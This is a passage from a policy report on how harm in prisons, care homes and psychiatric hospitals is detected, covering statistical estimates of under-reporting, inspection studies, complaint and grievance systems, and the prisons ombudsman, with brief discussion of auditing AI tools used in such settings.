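*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that the estimate is too low when the sources tend to find the same people, and too high when they tend to miss each other's cases. In closed institutions, the first problem seems more likely. An advocate and an auditor may both find the articulate patient with a visible injury and a persistent mother, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose 50 harmed patients each have a 60 percent chance of appearing on each list, and another 50 have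 a 10 percent chance. The expected list sizes and overlap would give an estimate of about 66, although the true number is 100.

Killings by American police officers are a useful comparison, because the people responsible may have some control over the official record. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) points out that perpetrators may conceal a killing, that families may be afraid to denounce it, and that lists tend to favour socially visible victims. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) found that two official sources each included about half of the expected number of homicides by officers. If the sources were independent, about a quarter of the deaths would be missing from both. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* objects that the true number was probably higher, because a death that attracted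 media attention was more likely to be in both.

The case in the last row of the table is worse because the error can't be detected from the data. If 60 residents cannot speak and staff never record their injuries, both lists and the overlap look the same as if those residents had not been harmed. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in Gaza, gives as one of the classic assumptions that everyone's chance of appearing on a list is clearly above zero.

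With three or more lists, statisticians can model links between sources and differences in people's visibility, although HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* cautions that this is not always feasible. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show that, however many lists there are, every such estimate relies on an untestable assumption about how the people on the lists relate to the people on none of them. Two models can fit the lists equally well and give very different totals. They advise against publishing any estimate if nobody can justify the assumption for the data in question.

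That is good advice, but the lists can still be useful. In the example, the 58 named people were harmed whether or not the estimate of 100 is right, and the audit alone found 28 of them. Comparisons between groups can also be informative. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* used two registers with 82,949 injuries between them and estimated that another 13,522 were on neither. Under-reporting was 22.6 percent among workers in precarious jobs and 15 percent among those in standard ones. This fits the idea that people in a weak position report less, and these workers could quit, unlike the people this report is about.

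### What duplicate reports reveal

Capture-recapture needs two sources of data. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, showed how to estimate reporting rates from one source if several people report the same problem. They studied the phone lines and apps through which residents tell a city about fallen trees or broken hydrants. They also proved that without information about duplicates, such data cannot be used to distinguish how often problems occur from how readily people report them.

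One method is to use the first report only as proof that the problem exists, and then measure how quickly further reports arrive. If ten fallen trees each lie in the street for 20 days after the first report, and residents send 20 more reports about them, that is 20 reports in 200 tree-days, or one every ten days per tree. If people were reporting at the same rate before the first report, a tree had been lying there for about ten days on average before anyone reported it.

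Liu and colleagues applied this to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. For a hazardous tree of average size in poor condition, the estimated delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. People reported more serious problems sooner. Neighbourhoods with more recorded incidents per tree had, if anything, slightly lower reporting rates, so the raw counts would have been a misleading measure of people's willingness to report.

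The method assumes that people report independently and at a steady rate, and that the agency keeps duplicate reports. Liu and colleagues say that it works for public problems such as potholes but does not easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in a flat. Some problems in a closed institution are public, and many people will notice if the heating fails or a fall alarm keeps sounding along a whole corridor. But an assault in a bedroom may have no witness except the victim, and a wrong risk score may be visible only to the staff who open the file.

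Even when several people know about a problem, their reports may not be independent. Colleagues can agree on what to write, and patients who see what happened to the first person to complain may keep quiet. When staff settle complaints informally, as Muckamore's often did, there are also no duplicate reports to count.

### Which groups complain more than their share

Individual reports can also show who is being harmed. In their proposal for aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues contrast two American systems. The consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Officials who run the vaccine reporting system instead look for side effects that are reported unusually often. Muckamore's staff investigated incidents one at a time, more like the finance regulator.

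*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for finding such patterns as reports come in. The test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who could have reported. Suppose wheelchair users are 10 percent of a care home chain's residents but make 25 percent of the complaints, which is 2.5 times their share of residents. They might be more willing to complain. But if we assume they are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average resident to report a given harm, their risk of harm is at least 2.5 / 1.25 = 2 times the average.

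An analyst can rerun the test after every new report. Repeated checks normally make a false alarm more likely, so the test sets a stricter threshold to account for this and for the number of groups. In their experiments, Dai and colleagues limited the chance of ever wrongly flagging a group as over-represented to 10 percent.

When applied to reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination, one version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241. Both groups turned out to be at higher risk. A second experiment, which used real mortgage decisions but simulated complaints, was harder. When the people with the best grounds for complaint were also the most likely to complain, the test needed an average of 638 reports to flag a group with at least 1.2 times its share, and more than 16,000 to flag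 one with at least 1.8 times its share.

Closed institutions have the advantage of knowing exactly who lives there. But a 20-bed ward will not generate hundreds of reports, so a regulator would have to pool reports from many institutions. The test also detects only groups that fare worse than others, so it would miss harm if staff treated everyone equally badly.

The assumption about reporting is a bigger problem. Suppose that 20 percent of residents cannot speak, that staff harm them three times as often as other residents, and that each harm to them is a tenth as likely to be reported. They would suffer 43 percent of the harm but account for only 7 percent of the reports. Because 7 percent is well below their 20 percent share of residents, the test would never flag them. Surveys adapted for people who do not speak, or visits by someone who knows them well, would be more likely to find the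 harm.

### Software that learns from staff

Reports from operators do lead to better products. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), clinicians using an AI tool that helps write medical notes submitted 107 comments over about three months. The team investigated the comments and made changes, such as changing the tool's instructions so that it would distinguish past medication orders from current ones. Patients presumably benefit from these changes too.

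But even operators report only a little of what they see. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined feedback on an AI medical scribe in a large American hospital system. Doctors left written comments on 467 of 50,123 appointments, or 0.93 percent. Of the 470 doctors, 415 left none and one left 151. A cluster of complaints about sleep medicine seems to have come mainly from one specialist, but a vendor could easily have concluded from it that the software was particularly bad in that field.

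The other doctors reported nothing, but their notes may still have contained errors. Dai and colleagues suggest that some may have corrected errors without reporting them. *One note in three* (2026), an independent audit of three commercial scribes, found a verified failure in about a quarter of 565 notes, even after excluding invented identities and dates. The audit covered different consultations, and its failure rate depended heavily on the standard applied, so dividing one figure by the other would not give a valid reporting rate. Still, the audit makes it hard to believe that 99 percent of the hospital's notes had nothing wrong with them.

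In a closed institution, feedback from staff may be skewed as well as sparse. For example, fall-detection software might have two settings: a sensitive one that produces 100 false alerts a month and misses 2 falls, and a quieter one that produces 20 false alerts and misses 10 falls. Staff might report half of the false alerts, which waste their time, but only a tenth of the missed falls, because some residents get up by themselves and staff do not always connect a fall with an alert that never came. The vendor would then expect about 50 reports a month from the sensitive setting and 11 from the quieter one. If it minimised reports, it would choose the quieter setting, which misses five times as many falls.

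The quieter setting might still be the right choice, since tired staff who hear too many false alerts may start ignoring real ones. But the number of reports is a poor way to decide, because it gives a false alert five times the weight of a missed fall. Residents might weigh the two errors very differently if they could report too.

The bias could be worse if the vendor also uses staff's responses as training data. For example, a camera system might alert a manager to a struggle in a bedroom, and a care worker involved in it might mark the alert as false. If the vendor trains the next version on that label, the software becomes a little less likely to report a similar struggle. Most staff would have no reason to mislabel an alert, and a vendor could have someone else check the labels. If the vendor did not check them and also used them to measure accuracy, the software would appear to be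 improving.

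## Studies of inspections and visits

Inspectors could in principle uncover harm even where almost none of it is reported, because they can notice bruises, talk to residents in private and compare what they hear with the records. Yet inspectors rated Whorlton Hall and the Hesley schools good while staff were abusing people there. Studies of many institutions give a fairer picture of inspection than such scandals do. The most detailed studies are of American nursing homes, where daily payroll records show staffing between inspections as well as during them.

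### How a visit works

HM Inspectorate of Prisons gives no notice of its main inspections. Its chief inspector, Charlie Taylor, described the routine to Parliament's Justice and Home Affairs Committee in January 2025 (*Prison culture*, 2025). The inspectors drive into the prison's car park, ring up and ask for keys. One of them takes photographs before anybody can start painting, and researchers survey the prisoners. The main team arrives the following Monday. When a committee member objected that staff would have cleaned up by then, Taylor replied that his inspector would already have seen everything and that the prisoners would tell the team anyway.

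HM Inspectorate of Prisons judges prisons on safety, respect, purposeful activity and preparation for release. According to its *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), it published full inspections of 40 adult prisons in England and Wales that year, as well as 17 follow-up reviews, which check progress on earlier concerns. If inspectors find something very serious, they can issue an Urgent Notification, which gives the minister 28 days to respond publicly with a plan. They issued four that year, including one for Oakhill, a secure training centre for children that they inspect jointly with Ofsted and the CQC.

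Care inspections are similar, but the CQC and Ofsted also register the services they inspect, so they can restrict or close a bad one. The CQC often brings an "expert by experience", who has used similar services or cared for someone who has. It also separately visits psychiatric wards to talk to detained patients.

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT), a Council of Europe body, sends delegations to prisons, police stations, psychiatric hospitals and care homes. It keeps its findings confidential until the country's government agrees to publish them, which most governments do. Confidentiality makes it easier for governments to cooperate, but the public may wait a long time to learn what a delegation found.

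| Body | Notice | Private interviews | Records | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM Inspectorate of Prisons | None for main inspections | Yes, plus a survey | Prison documents and data | Public report; follow-up at some prisons; no power to enforce |
| CQC | Usually none | Yes | Care plans, medicines charts | Public report; can restrict or close a service |
| Ofsted, in children's homes | Usually none | Yes | Children's files, restraint records | Public report; can restrict or close a home |
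| CPT | The government knows a visit is coming, but the delegation can add places without warning | Yes, under a treaty | Custody registers, medical notes | Confidential report, published if the government agrees |
| Independent Monitoring Boards | None; members can come on any day | Yes | Most prison records | Public annual report; no power to enforce |

### Whether visits reduce harm

The broadest study of preventive visits is Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), which covers 16 countries over 30 years. They grouped preventive measures into detention, prosecution, complaints and monitoring, and scored each country on how far its law and its practice met international standards. They also scored each country's torture by how frequent, widespread and severe it was, and examined which measures were associated with less torture.

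Less torture was most strongly associated with detention practice, such as whether police actually let a suspect see a lawyer promptly, whatever the law says. Monitoring had a weaker association, and complaints procedures had no measurable one. The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), which commissioned the research, interprets it as showing that monitoring bodies clearly reduce torture.

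That may well be right, but correlations across 16 countries cannot prove it, because a government that lets monitors in may already be trying to stop torture. Petersen, in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, notes that Carver and Handley did not analyse how the measures affect one another. If police officers follow the detention rules partly because monitors visit repeatedly, a comparison that treats the two separately underestimates the effect of monitoring.

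The study also provides little evidence about most closed institutions. It leaves out ill-treatment short of torture, which would exclude much of the neglect at Oakden. It also did not test national preventive mechanisms, since APT notes that only two of the countries had a working one, and only for part of the period.

The evidence on care homes is much better. American nursing homes must have an unannounced inspection at least every 15 months. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that 74 percent of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one. After an inspection, managers therefore know that the next routine one is almost certainly months away. To see how homes respond, Gandhi and colleagues combined payroll data with the shares of patients whom staff restrained or gave antipsychotic drugs into a weekly index of "effort".

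Effort stays fairly high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors may return to check that the home has corrected its faults. It then levels off, and rises again as the next inspection approaches. Patients' chances of surviving the following four weeks rise and fall in the same way. The homes do not seem to have been admitting healthier patients when effort was higher, because survival predicted from patients' condition before admission hardly changed.

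The effect on any one patient is small. An increase of one standard deviation in effort is associated with 5.4 percent lower mortality, but outside the week of the inspection, effort varies by only about 0.15 standard deviations, which implies a change in mortality of about 0.8 percent. Gandhi and colleagues put their estimates into a model of how homes behave and calculated that, across the whole country, the threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year compared with having no inspections, or 57 for every 1,000 inspections.

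Almost all of this benefit goes to short-stay patients, who are mostly recovering from a hospital stay. Survival barely changed over the cycle among people who had been in the home for more than 90 days. These residents live in the home, and their position is closest to that of a long-term psychiatric patient or a prisoner. Inspections may still help them in other ways. Across all patients, the ability to do everyday tasks such as eating and using the toilet also improved when effort was high, and pressure ulcers showed a similar but weaker pattern.

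### Surprise visits and staged days

A nursing home can make itself look better while inspectors are there, even if nobody knew the date in advance. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, compared the days around an inspection with ordinary days at the same home. At the peak, nurses worked a combined 10.2 extra hours a day and nurse assistants 6.6. Admissions fell by 9 percent and temporary discharges, mostly to hospitals, rose by 4 percent, so inspectors saw more staff and slightly fewer patients than usual. Staffing fell back to normal, or a little below, the day after they left.

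Chen and Dillender call this gaming. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that some of it may be more innocent, with homes calling in extra staff to show inspectors round and help with interviews. That would not explain why patients went to hospital and came back within two weeks.

The evidence that unannounced inspections find more problems than announced ones is surprisingly weak. Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, had Dutch nursing homes inspected first without notice and later with it. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, though they gave inspectors a better idea of the care residents were receiving. Announced visits were better for assessing how a home was organised, presumably because the right managers and documents were available. The study was exploratory, and a literature search found only three other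 relevant articles.

Hospitals provide a little more evidence. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* describes a Danish trial in which unannounced visits were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems. An Australian literature review, *Short Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods*, found too little research to say which kind works better.

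These comparisons mostly concern what inspectors find, but surprise may matter more for how staff behave. *Hospitals Have Lower Death Rates During Surprise Inspections* (Rapaport, 2017) reports on a study of 1,984 American hospitals. In that study, 7.03 percent of patients admitted during a surprise inspection died within 30 days, a slightly lower share than in other weeks.

One remedy is to make the timing of visits harder to guess. Gandhi and colleagues found that homes' effort rises quickly as the risk of inspection first climbs above zero, and more slowly after that. A modest risk every week should therefore produce more effort overall than a high risk concentrated in a few months. In their model, unpredictable timing would save about 89 more lives a year, an increase of 10 percent, with the same number of inspections. Some homes would go longer without a visit, so regulators would have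 2.7 percent less information about quality in an average week. The gain seems to outweigh that loss, but the estimates come from a simulation, and no regulator has yet tried unpredictable timing in the way the model assumes.

### What a good rating means

Inspection ratings might be worthless if homes improve their care only while inspectors are there. Chen and Dillender tested this by asking whether patients in highly rated homes were less likely to die. A simple comparison would be misleading, because sicker patients may end up in worse homes. The study therefore used whether each patient lived nearer to a home with an above-median or a below-median inspection rating, which affects where patients go but has little to do with how ill they are.

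A study of 5.6 million cases from more than 15,000 homes estimated that going to a highly rated home lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or 5.2 percent of the average. The relationship was stronger among homes that added fewer staff for the inspection. Ratings therefore do help identify better homes, even though most homes probably look better during an inspection than they really are.

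Ratings give little information about any particular home. They explained only 10.3 percent of the variation in homes' effects on mortality, so many highly rated homes must be worse than many low-rated ones. Mortality is also a poor guide to abuse, since a home with excellent nurses could have a low death rate even while one care worker abuses residents at night.

### Why inspectors miss abuse

American inspection teams spend an average of 4.9 days in a nursing home, a little over 1 percent of the year. If a worker assaulted someone on a ward about once a month, at random times, a five-day inspection would have roughly a 15 percent chance of coinciding with an assault. The actual chance is presumably lower, because the worker would wait until the inspectors had gone.

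Inspectors therefore have to rely on what people tell them and what staff have written down. Private interviews are much less useful where most patients cannot speak, as at Muckamore, or are afraid of what will happen after the inspectors leave. The records may be no better. Staff at American homes left 43 percent of serious falls out of their assessments, so an inspector who checked those assessments would not have found these falls.

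Defenders of inspection can reply that it mainly serves purposes other than catching assaults in progress. Inspectors set standards that apply all year, and they can find conditions in which abuse is more likely, such as staff shortages and heavy use of restraint. Muckamore's inspectors found both. The nursing-home studies show that the prospect of a visit also improves care.

This reply is good for staffing and routine care, because managers know that inspectors will count nurses and so hire more of them. It is less convincing for deliberate abuse in private, because a worker who is confident that no one will believe the victim has little reason to fear a yearly inspection. Frequent visits by people whom residents get to know may detect more of this abuse, which is an argument for lay visitors, but the nursing-home studies did not test that.

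### What happens to recommendations

HM Inspectorate of Prisons has no power to make a prison act on the problems it finds. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 18th July 2018* (2018), the opposition peer Lord Beecham said that prisons had fully achieved only 38 percent of its recommendations, and that the share they had not achieved had grown from 35 percent to nearly 50 percent in five years. In 2025 Taylor told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee, "Things are going well if 50% of our concerns get dealt with." He added that this was better than inspectors normally see.

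Since 2019, inspectors have returned to some of the prisons that worried them most. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Independent Reviews of Progress (IRPs)* describes these visits as assessments of outcomes for prisoners. The results vary a great deal. *HMP Wormwood Scrubs* (2026) records good or reasonable progress on four of nine concerns at the London prison and no meaningful progress on three. *HMP Featherstone* (2026) records good or reasonable progress on seven of ten concerns at the prison near Wolverhampton. At Swaleside in Kent, a full inspection in 2025 found that the prison had not fully addressed any of the concerns from 2023.

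Governors cannot fix everything on the list. Taylor gave the example of Long Lartin, where the cells have no toilets and men locked up at night must join an electronic queue to be let out to use one, or use a bucket. He was less forgiving of prisons that fail to provide soap. He also named several prisons that had improved greatly after a bad report, including Chelmsford, which he said was "almost transformed".

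The share of recommendations carried out is a rather crude measure. Inspectors could raise it by asking only for easy things, and a prison could write a new policy without changing how officers treat anyone. It would be more useful to know whether prisoners are better off. Chen and Dillender studied a similar question in nursing homes, for 14 kinds of official citation. Some led to lasting improvements in the care they covered, but those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect.

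That gives some support to people who want prison inspectors to have stronger powers. A House of Lords committee concluded in July 2025 that the inspectorate's recommendations have little impact and that Independent Monitoring Boards have lost influence, according to UK Parliament. A commentary in the Law Gazette calls for inspectors to be able to put prisons into special measures and demand reports on what has changed. When the monitoring boards published their latest national report in June 2026, the chief executive of a penal reform charity said in Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2026) that ministers and the prison service had too often "noted and ignored" the boards' warnings.

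### What inspectors would need to examine AI

HM Inspectorate of Prisons says its inspectors look around, give out questionnaires, talk to people and read documents. These methods can reveal quite a lot about AI. A patient may tell an inspector that the camera in her bedroom frightens her, and a nurse may admit to ignoring its alerts. But an inspector cannot tell by looking around that a risk score is wrong, and a prisoner who does not know the score exists cannot mention it in a questionnaire.

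Inspectors would first need a list of installed systems showing what each one does, whom it is used on, which software version and settings are running, and who receives the results. An institution may be unable to produce this list. Muckamore's managers, for example, did not know their own cameras were recording. Police Scotland could not tell a specialist reviewer in 2024 how many images of people it held, according to Holyrood's *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner launches new strategic plan*.

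Inspectors would also need the system's logs, which record events such as when it raised an alert, how long staff took to respond, and when somebody switched it off or changed its sensitivity. Logs could partly solve the problem of facilities staging good practice for a visit. Gandhi and colleagues could see effort fall between inspections only because homes have to submit daily payroll data. Similarly, with six months of logs, an inspector could compare the week of the visit with the other 25. If nurses answered alerts in two minutes that week and in fifteen the rest of the time, the home would find it hard to justify the difference.

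An inspector cannot tell from a log whether a care worker was right to dismiss an alert, and the log has no entry for a fall that the software missed. The inspector would have to look for missed falls in hospital records, as the American inspector general did. The vendor may hold the logs, or delete them after a few weeks, so the buyer would need to settle access and storage in the contract.

Somebody then has to understand the material, but training every inspector to do so would be wasteful, since hundreds of homes may use the same product. A small national team could examine the product once and tell ordinary inspectors what to check on site, such as whether a home has turned the sensitivity down. American nursing home inspections offer a precedent, since every team must include a registered nurse to handle questions that need clinical knowledge. Ordinary inspectors would still be better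 placed to judge how the software affects life on the ward.

Scotland may try a version of this by giving prisons a specialist overseer. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, Brian Plastow, currently oversees how the police collect, use and destroy biometric data such as fingerprints and facial images. On 27 November 2026 the Scottish Government announced a "scoping exercise" on extending his role to prisons (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Extending biometrics oversight to prisons in Scotland would strengthen security, says Commissioner*). All Scottish prisons take prisoners' fingerprints and photographs, and staff wear body cameras that record in certain situations. The announcement followed a consultation that drew only 14 responses (Scottish Government, 2026, *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner*). Ministers have not yet committed to the change, which would need new regulations.

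Wendy Sinclair-Gieben, then Scotland's chief inspector of prisons, told Plastow that she would welcome his oversight of biometrics in prisons because the subject was specialised and raised human rights questions, according to Holyrood's *Chief inspector of prisons would welcome oversight over use of biometric technology*. Data protection and covert surveillance already had their own regulators, but no independent body had general oversight of how prisons openly used biometrics.

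Plastow's office would have to fit prisons in with its existing work. The Scottish Police Authority's *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner annual update 27 November 2025* (2025) lists four thematic reviews up to 2029, along with checks in 2027 and 2029 on whether police bodies follow his code of practice. At that pace he would review a prison system's policies and data but would be unlikely to notice a problem on one wing. His counterpart for England and Wales, William Webster, supports including prisons and wants the Scottish role to have stronger inspection and compliance powers, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics watchdog backs expanded oversight role for Scotland*.

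The proposal would also cover only some of the AI that prisons might use. Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, drew attention to the growth of AI-enabled surveillance in his *Letter to Convenor Criminal Justice Committee June 2026* (2026). Facial recognition would clearly fall within his remit, but a score that predicts violence from a prisoner's disciplinary record would not, because it involves no biometric data. Nigel Ironside of the Scottish Prison Service writes in *Digital inclusion belongs at the heart of prison modernisation* (2026) that the service does not use AI for any kind of prisoner assessment, but that it is "merely a matter of time" before AI helps with such decisions.

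## Studies of complaints systems, ombudsmen and advocates

A prison in England may go years between full inspections, but a prisoner can fill in a complaint form on the day something goes wrong. Complaints should therefore pick up problems that inspectors miss, provided that someone independent reads them, though many never reach an independent reader. The most detailed figures come from American federal prisons and the ombudsman for prisons in England and Wales. Some other bodies send a person into the institution without waiting for a complaint.

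### From a cell to a court

A federal prisoner in the United States must first try to settle a problem informally by talking to the person responsible for it. The prisoner can then submit a form to the warden, appeal to a regional office, and finally appeal to the Bureau of Prisons' central office in Washington. Nam-Sonenstein (2026) points out in *In federal prisons, the grievance system is designed to reject nearly all* that the first step alone can deter people, especially if the person responsible is a guard.

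*'Rejected'* (2026), an investigation by The Marshall Project with the broadcaster NPR, describes how Terri McGuire Mollica went through every stage of the federal prison grievance process. A doctor at a federal prison in Alabama found a growth on her uterus in 2016. Officials never scheduled surgery, and she filed a grievance in December 2019. Six months later the warden replied that she had an appointment with a gynaecologist but could not know the date, for security reasons. After another six months, the regional office told her that nobody had recommended surgery. She then wrote to officials in Washington and received no reply.

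When Mollica sued, a judge dismissed the case because she had not completed the grievance process. Officials had never recorded her final appeal. Her lawyers could prove she had sent it, partly because she had used certified mail, and an appeals court revived the case in August 2025. By June 2026 she still had no date for surgery. Another prisoner, whose cellmate had stabbed him and blinded him in one eye, said he had left his final appeal in the prison mail room in a stamped envelope. He lost his case after the Bureau said the appeal never arrived.

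The Marshall Project found that federal prison officials granted just under 7 percent of grievances in 2000 and less than 2 percent in 2023. Of those decided in 2023, officials rejected almost half on procedural grounds, denied a quarter on their merits and closed another 29 percent for other reasons, often with a vague reply "for informational purposes only". State prison systems count grievances differently, but in 2023 California granted roughly 15 percent and Texas resolved just over 4 percent in the prisoner's favour.

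A low success rate does not prove that officials are turning down good complaints, since some grievances are trivial and some prisoners get help without a formal grant. Nam-Sonenstein analysed 65,712 medical grievances filed over a decade. Officials granted 940 (1.4 percent) and denied 9,312 on the merits, so prisoners won about 9 percent of the cases clearly decided on the merits. Another third failed because of how the prisoner had filed them, and about half were marked "closed, other", which Nam-Sonenstein treats as administrative dismissals. The Bureau says that "informational" replies are for cases that need no corrective action. Some of these prisoners may have seen a doctor and others may have got nothing, but the database does not record which.

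The procedural rejections are more troubling, because nobody considered whether those complaints were justified. Lawyers and prisoners told The Marshall Project that the Bureau had rejected complaints for being written in pencil and for misspelling an alleged abuser's surname. The Bureau denies rejecting complaints solely for such reasons, and says that prisoners who get no reply in time can appeal to the next level. The system was simpler when the Bureau introduced it in 1974, with two levels of review, and officials granted more than a third of complaints in a four-month trial at three prisons.

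Patients and care home residents in England have to complain to the provider before they can go to an ombudsman. The health ombudsman has ruled on a complaint about bedroom cameras. But a complaint may never leave the ward, as often happened at Muckamore Abbey Hospital in Northern Ireland.

### The exhaustion rule

An American prisoner can also lose the right to sue because of a paperwork mistake. The Prison Litigation Reform Act, which Congress passed in 1996, requires prisoners to "exhaust" the available internal procedures before bringing a federal lawsuit about prison conditions. They must also meet the prison's deadlines and follow its filing rules, which the courts call "proper exhaustion". Congress wanted fewer and better lawsuits because it reasoned that too many weak claims could crowd out the good ones. Trying the prison first has some merit, since a warden can get a broken heater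 fixed much faster than a judge can.

Prisons write the complaint rules and handle the forms, even though they are the likely defendants if a prisoner sues. Before 1996, prison systems could require prisoners to use their complaints procedures before going to court only if they showed that the procedures were fair and accessible. The Prison Litigation Reform Act removed that condition. Margo Schlanger, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told The Marshall Project that prisons now have an incentive to complicate the process. Colin Prince, a civil rights lawyer who represents a federal prisoner, told The Marshall Project (2026) that staff have a "chokehold over access to the courts".

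Prisoners do not have to exhaust a grievance procedure before suing if staff used threats to stop them using it, but they may have to prove the threats. This was at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Perttu v. Richards* (2025). Kyle Richards, a prisoner in Michigan, alleged that a prison employee, Thomas Perttu, had sexually abused him, destroyed his grievance forms and threatened to kill him if he filed more. Perttu denied destroying the forms and submitted a statement from the prison's grievance coordinator that there was no record of such grievances.

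The records would look the same whether Richards had never complained or Perttu had torn up the forms. A magistrate judge heard Richards's witnesses by video, did not find them credible and recommended dismissing the case. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a jury must settle this kind of dispute when it overlaps with the substance of the lawsuit, but it did not decide who was telling the truth. The ruling may help other prisoners with similar claims, but only if they reach a federal court.

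New York prisoners describe similar interference in *Smoke Screen* (2023), by the Correctional Association of New York, the independent monitor that warned about Marcy. The association sent a survey to 2,805 prisoners and received 540 replies. *Smoke Screen* describes staff intercepting grievances before or after they reached the drop box, false claims that prisoners had missed deadlines, and widespread retaliation and fear of it. Even so, prisoners used the system heavily and saw it as vital. Fewer than one in five prisoners replied, so the survey can't show how common the interference or retaliation is. Prisoners with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and the most frightened less likely.

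Federal prisoners must file most grievances with guards, which they say exposes them to retaliation and even physical abuse, according to The Marshall Project's *Grievances (from incarcerated people)*. Handling complaints badly may harm staff too. Prison Legal News' *BOP Grievance System Can Foster Compliance or Defiance* reports that research by David Bierie supports a common belief among academics and policymakers that failing to respond to prisoners' complaints contributes to violence.

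### What the prisons ombudsman finds

Prisoners in England and Wales who are unhappy with their prison's answer to a complaint can go to the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman, which is independent of the prison service. Its *Annual Report 2025 to 2026* (2026) records 5,226 complaints, nearly all about prisons. The office sent back 2,021 of them, or 39 percent, because the person had not finished the internal process. It completed 2,150 investigations and found for the complainant in 31 percent of them, which is about 13 for every 100 complaints received.

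That is a much higher success rate than in American federal prisons, but the two figures describe different stages of the complaints process. The ombudsman sees complaints from people who have already persisted through the prison's own process, and declines those that raise no substantial issue. Many complaints are about everyday matters. In June 2026, the ombudsman partially upheld a complaint from a prisoner at Full Sutton who had waited too long for his broken wheeled walking frame to be replaced, according to the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman's *Complaint summaries*.

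Prisoners complain to the ombudsman most often about lost or damaged property, and just over half of those complaints are upheld. The ombudsman, Adrian Usher, points out that his staff examine exactly the same facts as the prison did. Prisoners with a strong case are probably more likely to persist, so prisons may do better than this with property complaints in general. But if prisons get so many fairly simple cases wrong, it is hard to be confident about how they handle allegations against their own staff.

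Some prisoners struggle to get the paperwork they need to complain. In a survey of people who had complained to the ombudsman, 35 percent said complaint forms were hard to get, and 61 percent could not get a free photocopy of their papers. Only about 50 people answered. All of them had reached the ombudsman, so the survey leaves out anyone who gave up earlier.

Children in custody complain very little. The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman's *Complaints from young people in custody* (2017) described their share of complaints as disproportionately small. According to the ombudsman's *2022 to 2023 Annual Report*, young people who later spoke to investigators thought the internal process took too long and knew little about the ombudsman. In 2025–26 the office received 42 complaints from youth custody and upheld 42 percent of those it investigated, well above the overall rate. The ombudsman's inquiry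 into decades of physical and sexual abuse at Medomsley, a youth detention centre that closed in the 1980s, concluded that young people still rely on staff to make the complaints process work, as they did then.

The Howard League's *Howard League responds to Prisons and Probation Ombudsman bulletin on staff behaviour* says that many people from racialised minorities distrust the complaints process so much that they do not use it. Yet the ombudsman receives a disproportionately high number of complaints from black and Asian prisoners. Both could be true if these prisoners have more to complain about.

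On 12 November 2026 the ombudsman published a bulletin on staff behaviour, which has consistently been the second most common subject of complaints over the past five years. The bulletin analyses upheld complaints about use of force, assault, bullying and other conduct. The Howard League, a penal reform charity, says it describes many investigations of assault and force that lacked evidence because staff had not used their body-worn cameras.

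The charity had brought two of the complaints itself. In one, two officers used PAVA, an incapacitating spray, on a man who said he was obeying an instruction to kneel. The prison had not kept the body-worn or CCTV footage, so the investigator struggled to establish whether the officers had acted lawfully. In the other, a young person suffered serious damage to his teeth when staff used force during a strip search. The prison could not produce the document authorising the search, and staff disagreed about why he was searched. The investigator concluded that the prison had no authority to search him in that way.

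The bulletin covers only upheld complaints, so it may understate the problem. It would leave out any complaint that an investigator could not uphold because there was no footage.

Investigating officers' use of force is difficult even when staff cooperate. The Victorian Ombudsman (2022), in Australia, describes prisoners' allegations as usually hard to investigate and harder to substantiate. It also accepts that officers may often need to use force and that some allegations are vexatious. Usher's main objection is that, in nearly all cases in England and Wales, the officer's own colleagues in the same prison investigate. He wants an independent body to do it, like the one that deals with complaints against the police. *Ombudsman concerned about prison staff behaviour* (Webster, 2026) reports that he also wants greater consequences for staff misconduct.

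The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman can only recommend changes. Prisons and other services accepted 379 of its 427 recommendations from complaints in 2025–26, with 40 awaiting a reply. They sent evidence that they had carried out 93 percent of those they accepted, but a prison can issue a notice to staff and send a copy as evidence without changing much in practice. The ombudsman reports repeating recommendations, sometimes to a prison that had already agreed an action plan.

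### Help that does not wait for a complaint

The ombudsman also investigates deaths in custody without needing a complaint, though these investigations start too late to help the person who died. The office started 455 of them in 2025–26, including some into the deaths of people who had recently left prison. Its investigators have repeatedly found that staff recorded checks they never made. After earlier cases, prison governors received guidance to use CCTV to confirm that suicide-prevention checks had taken place.

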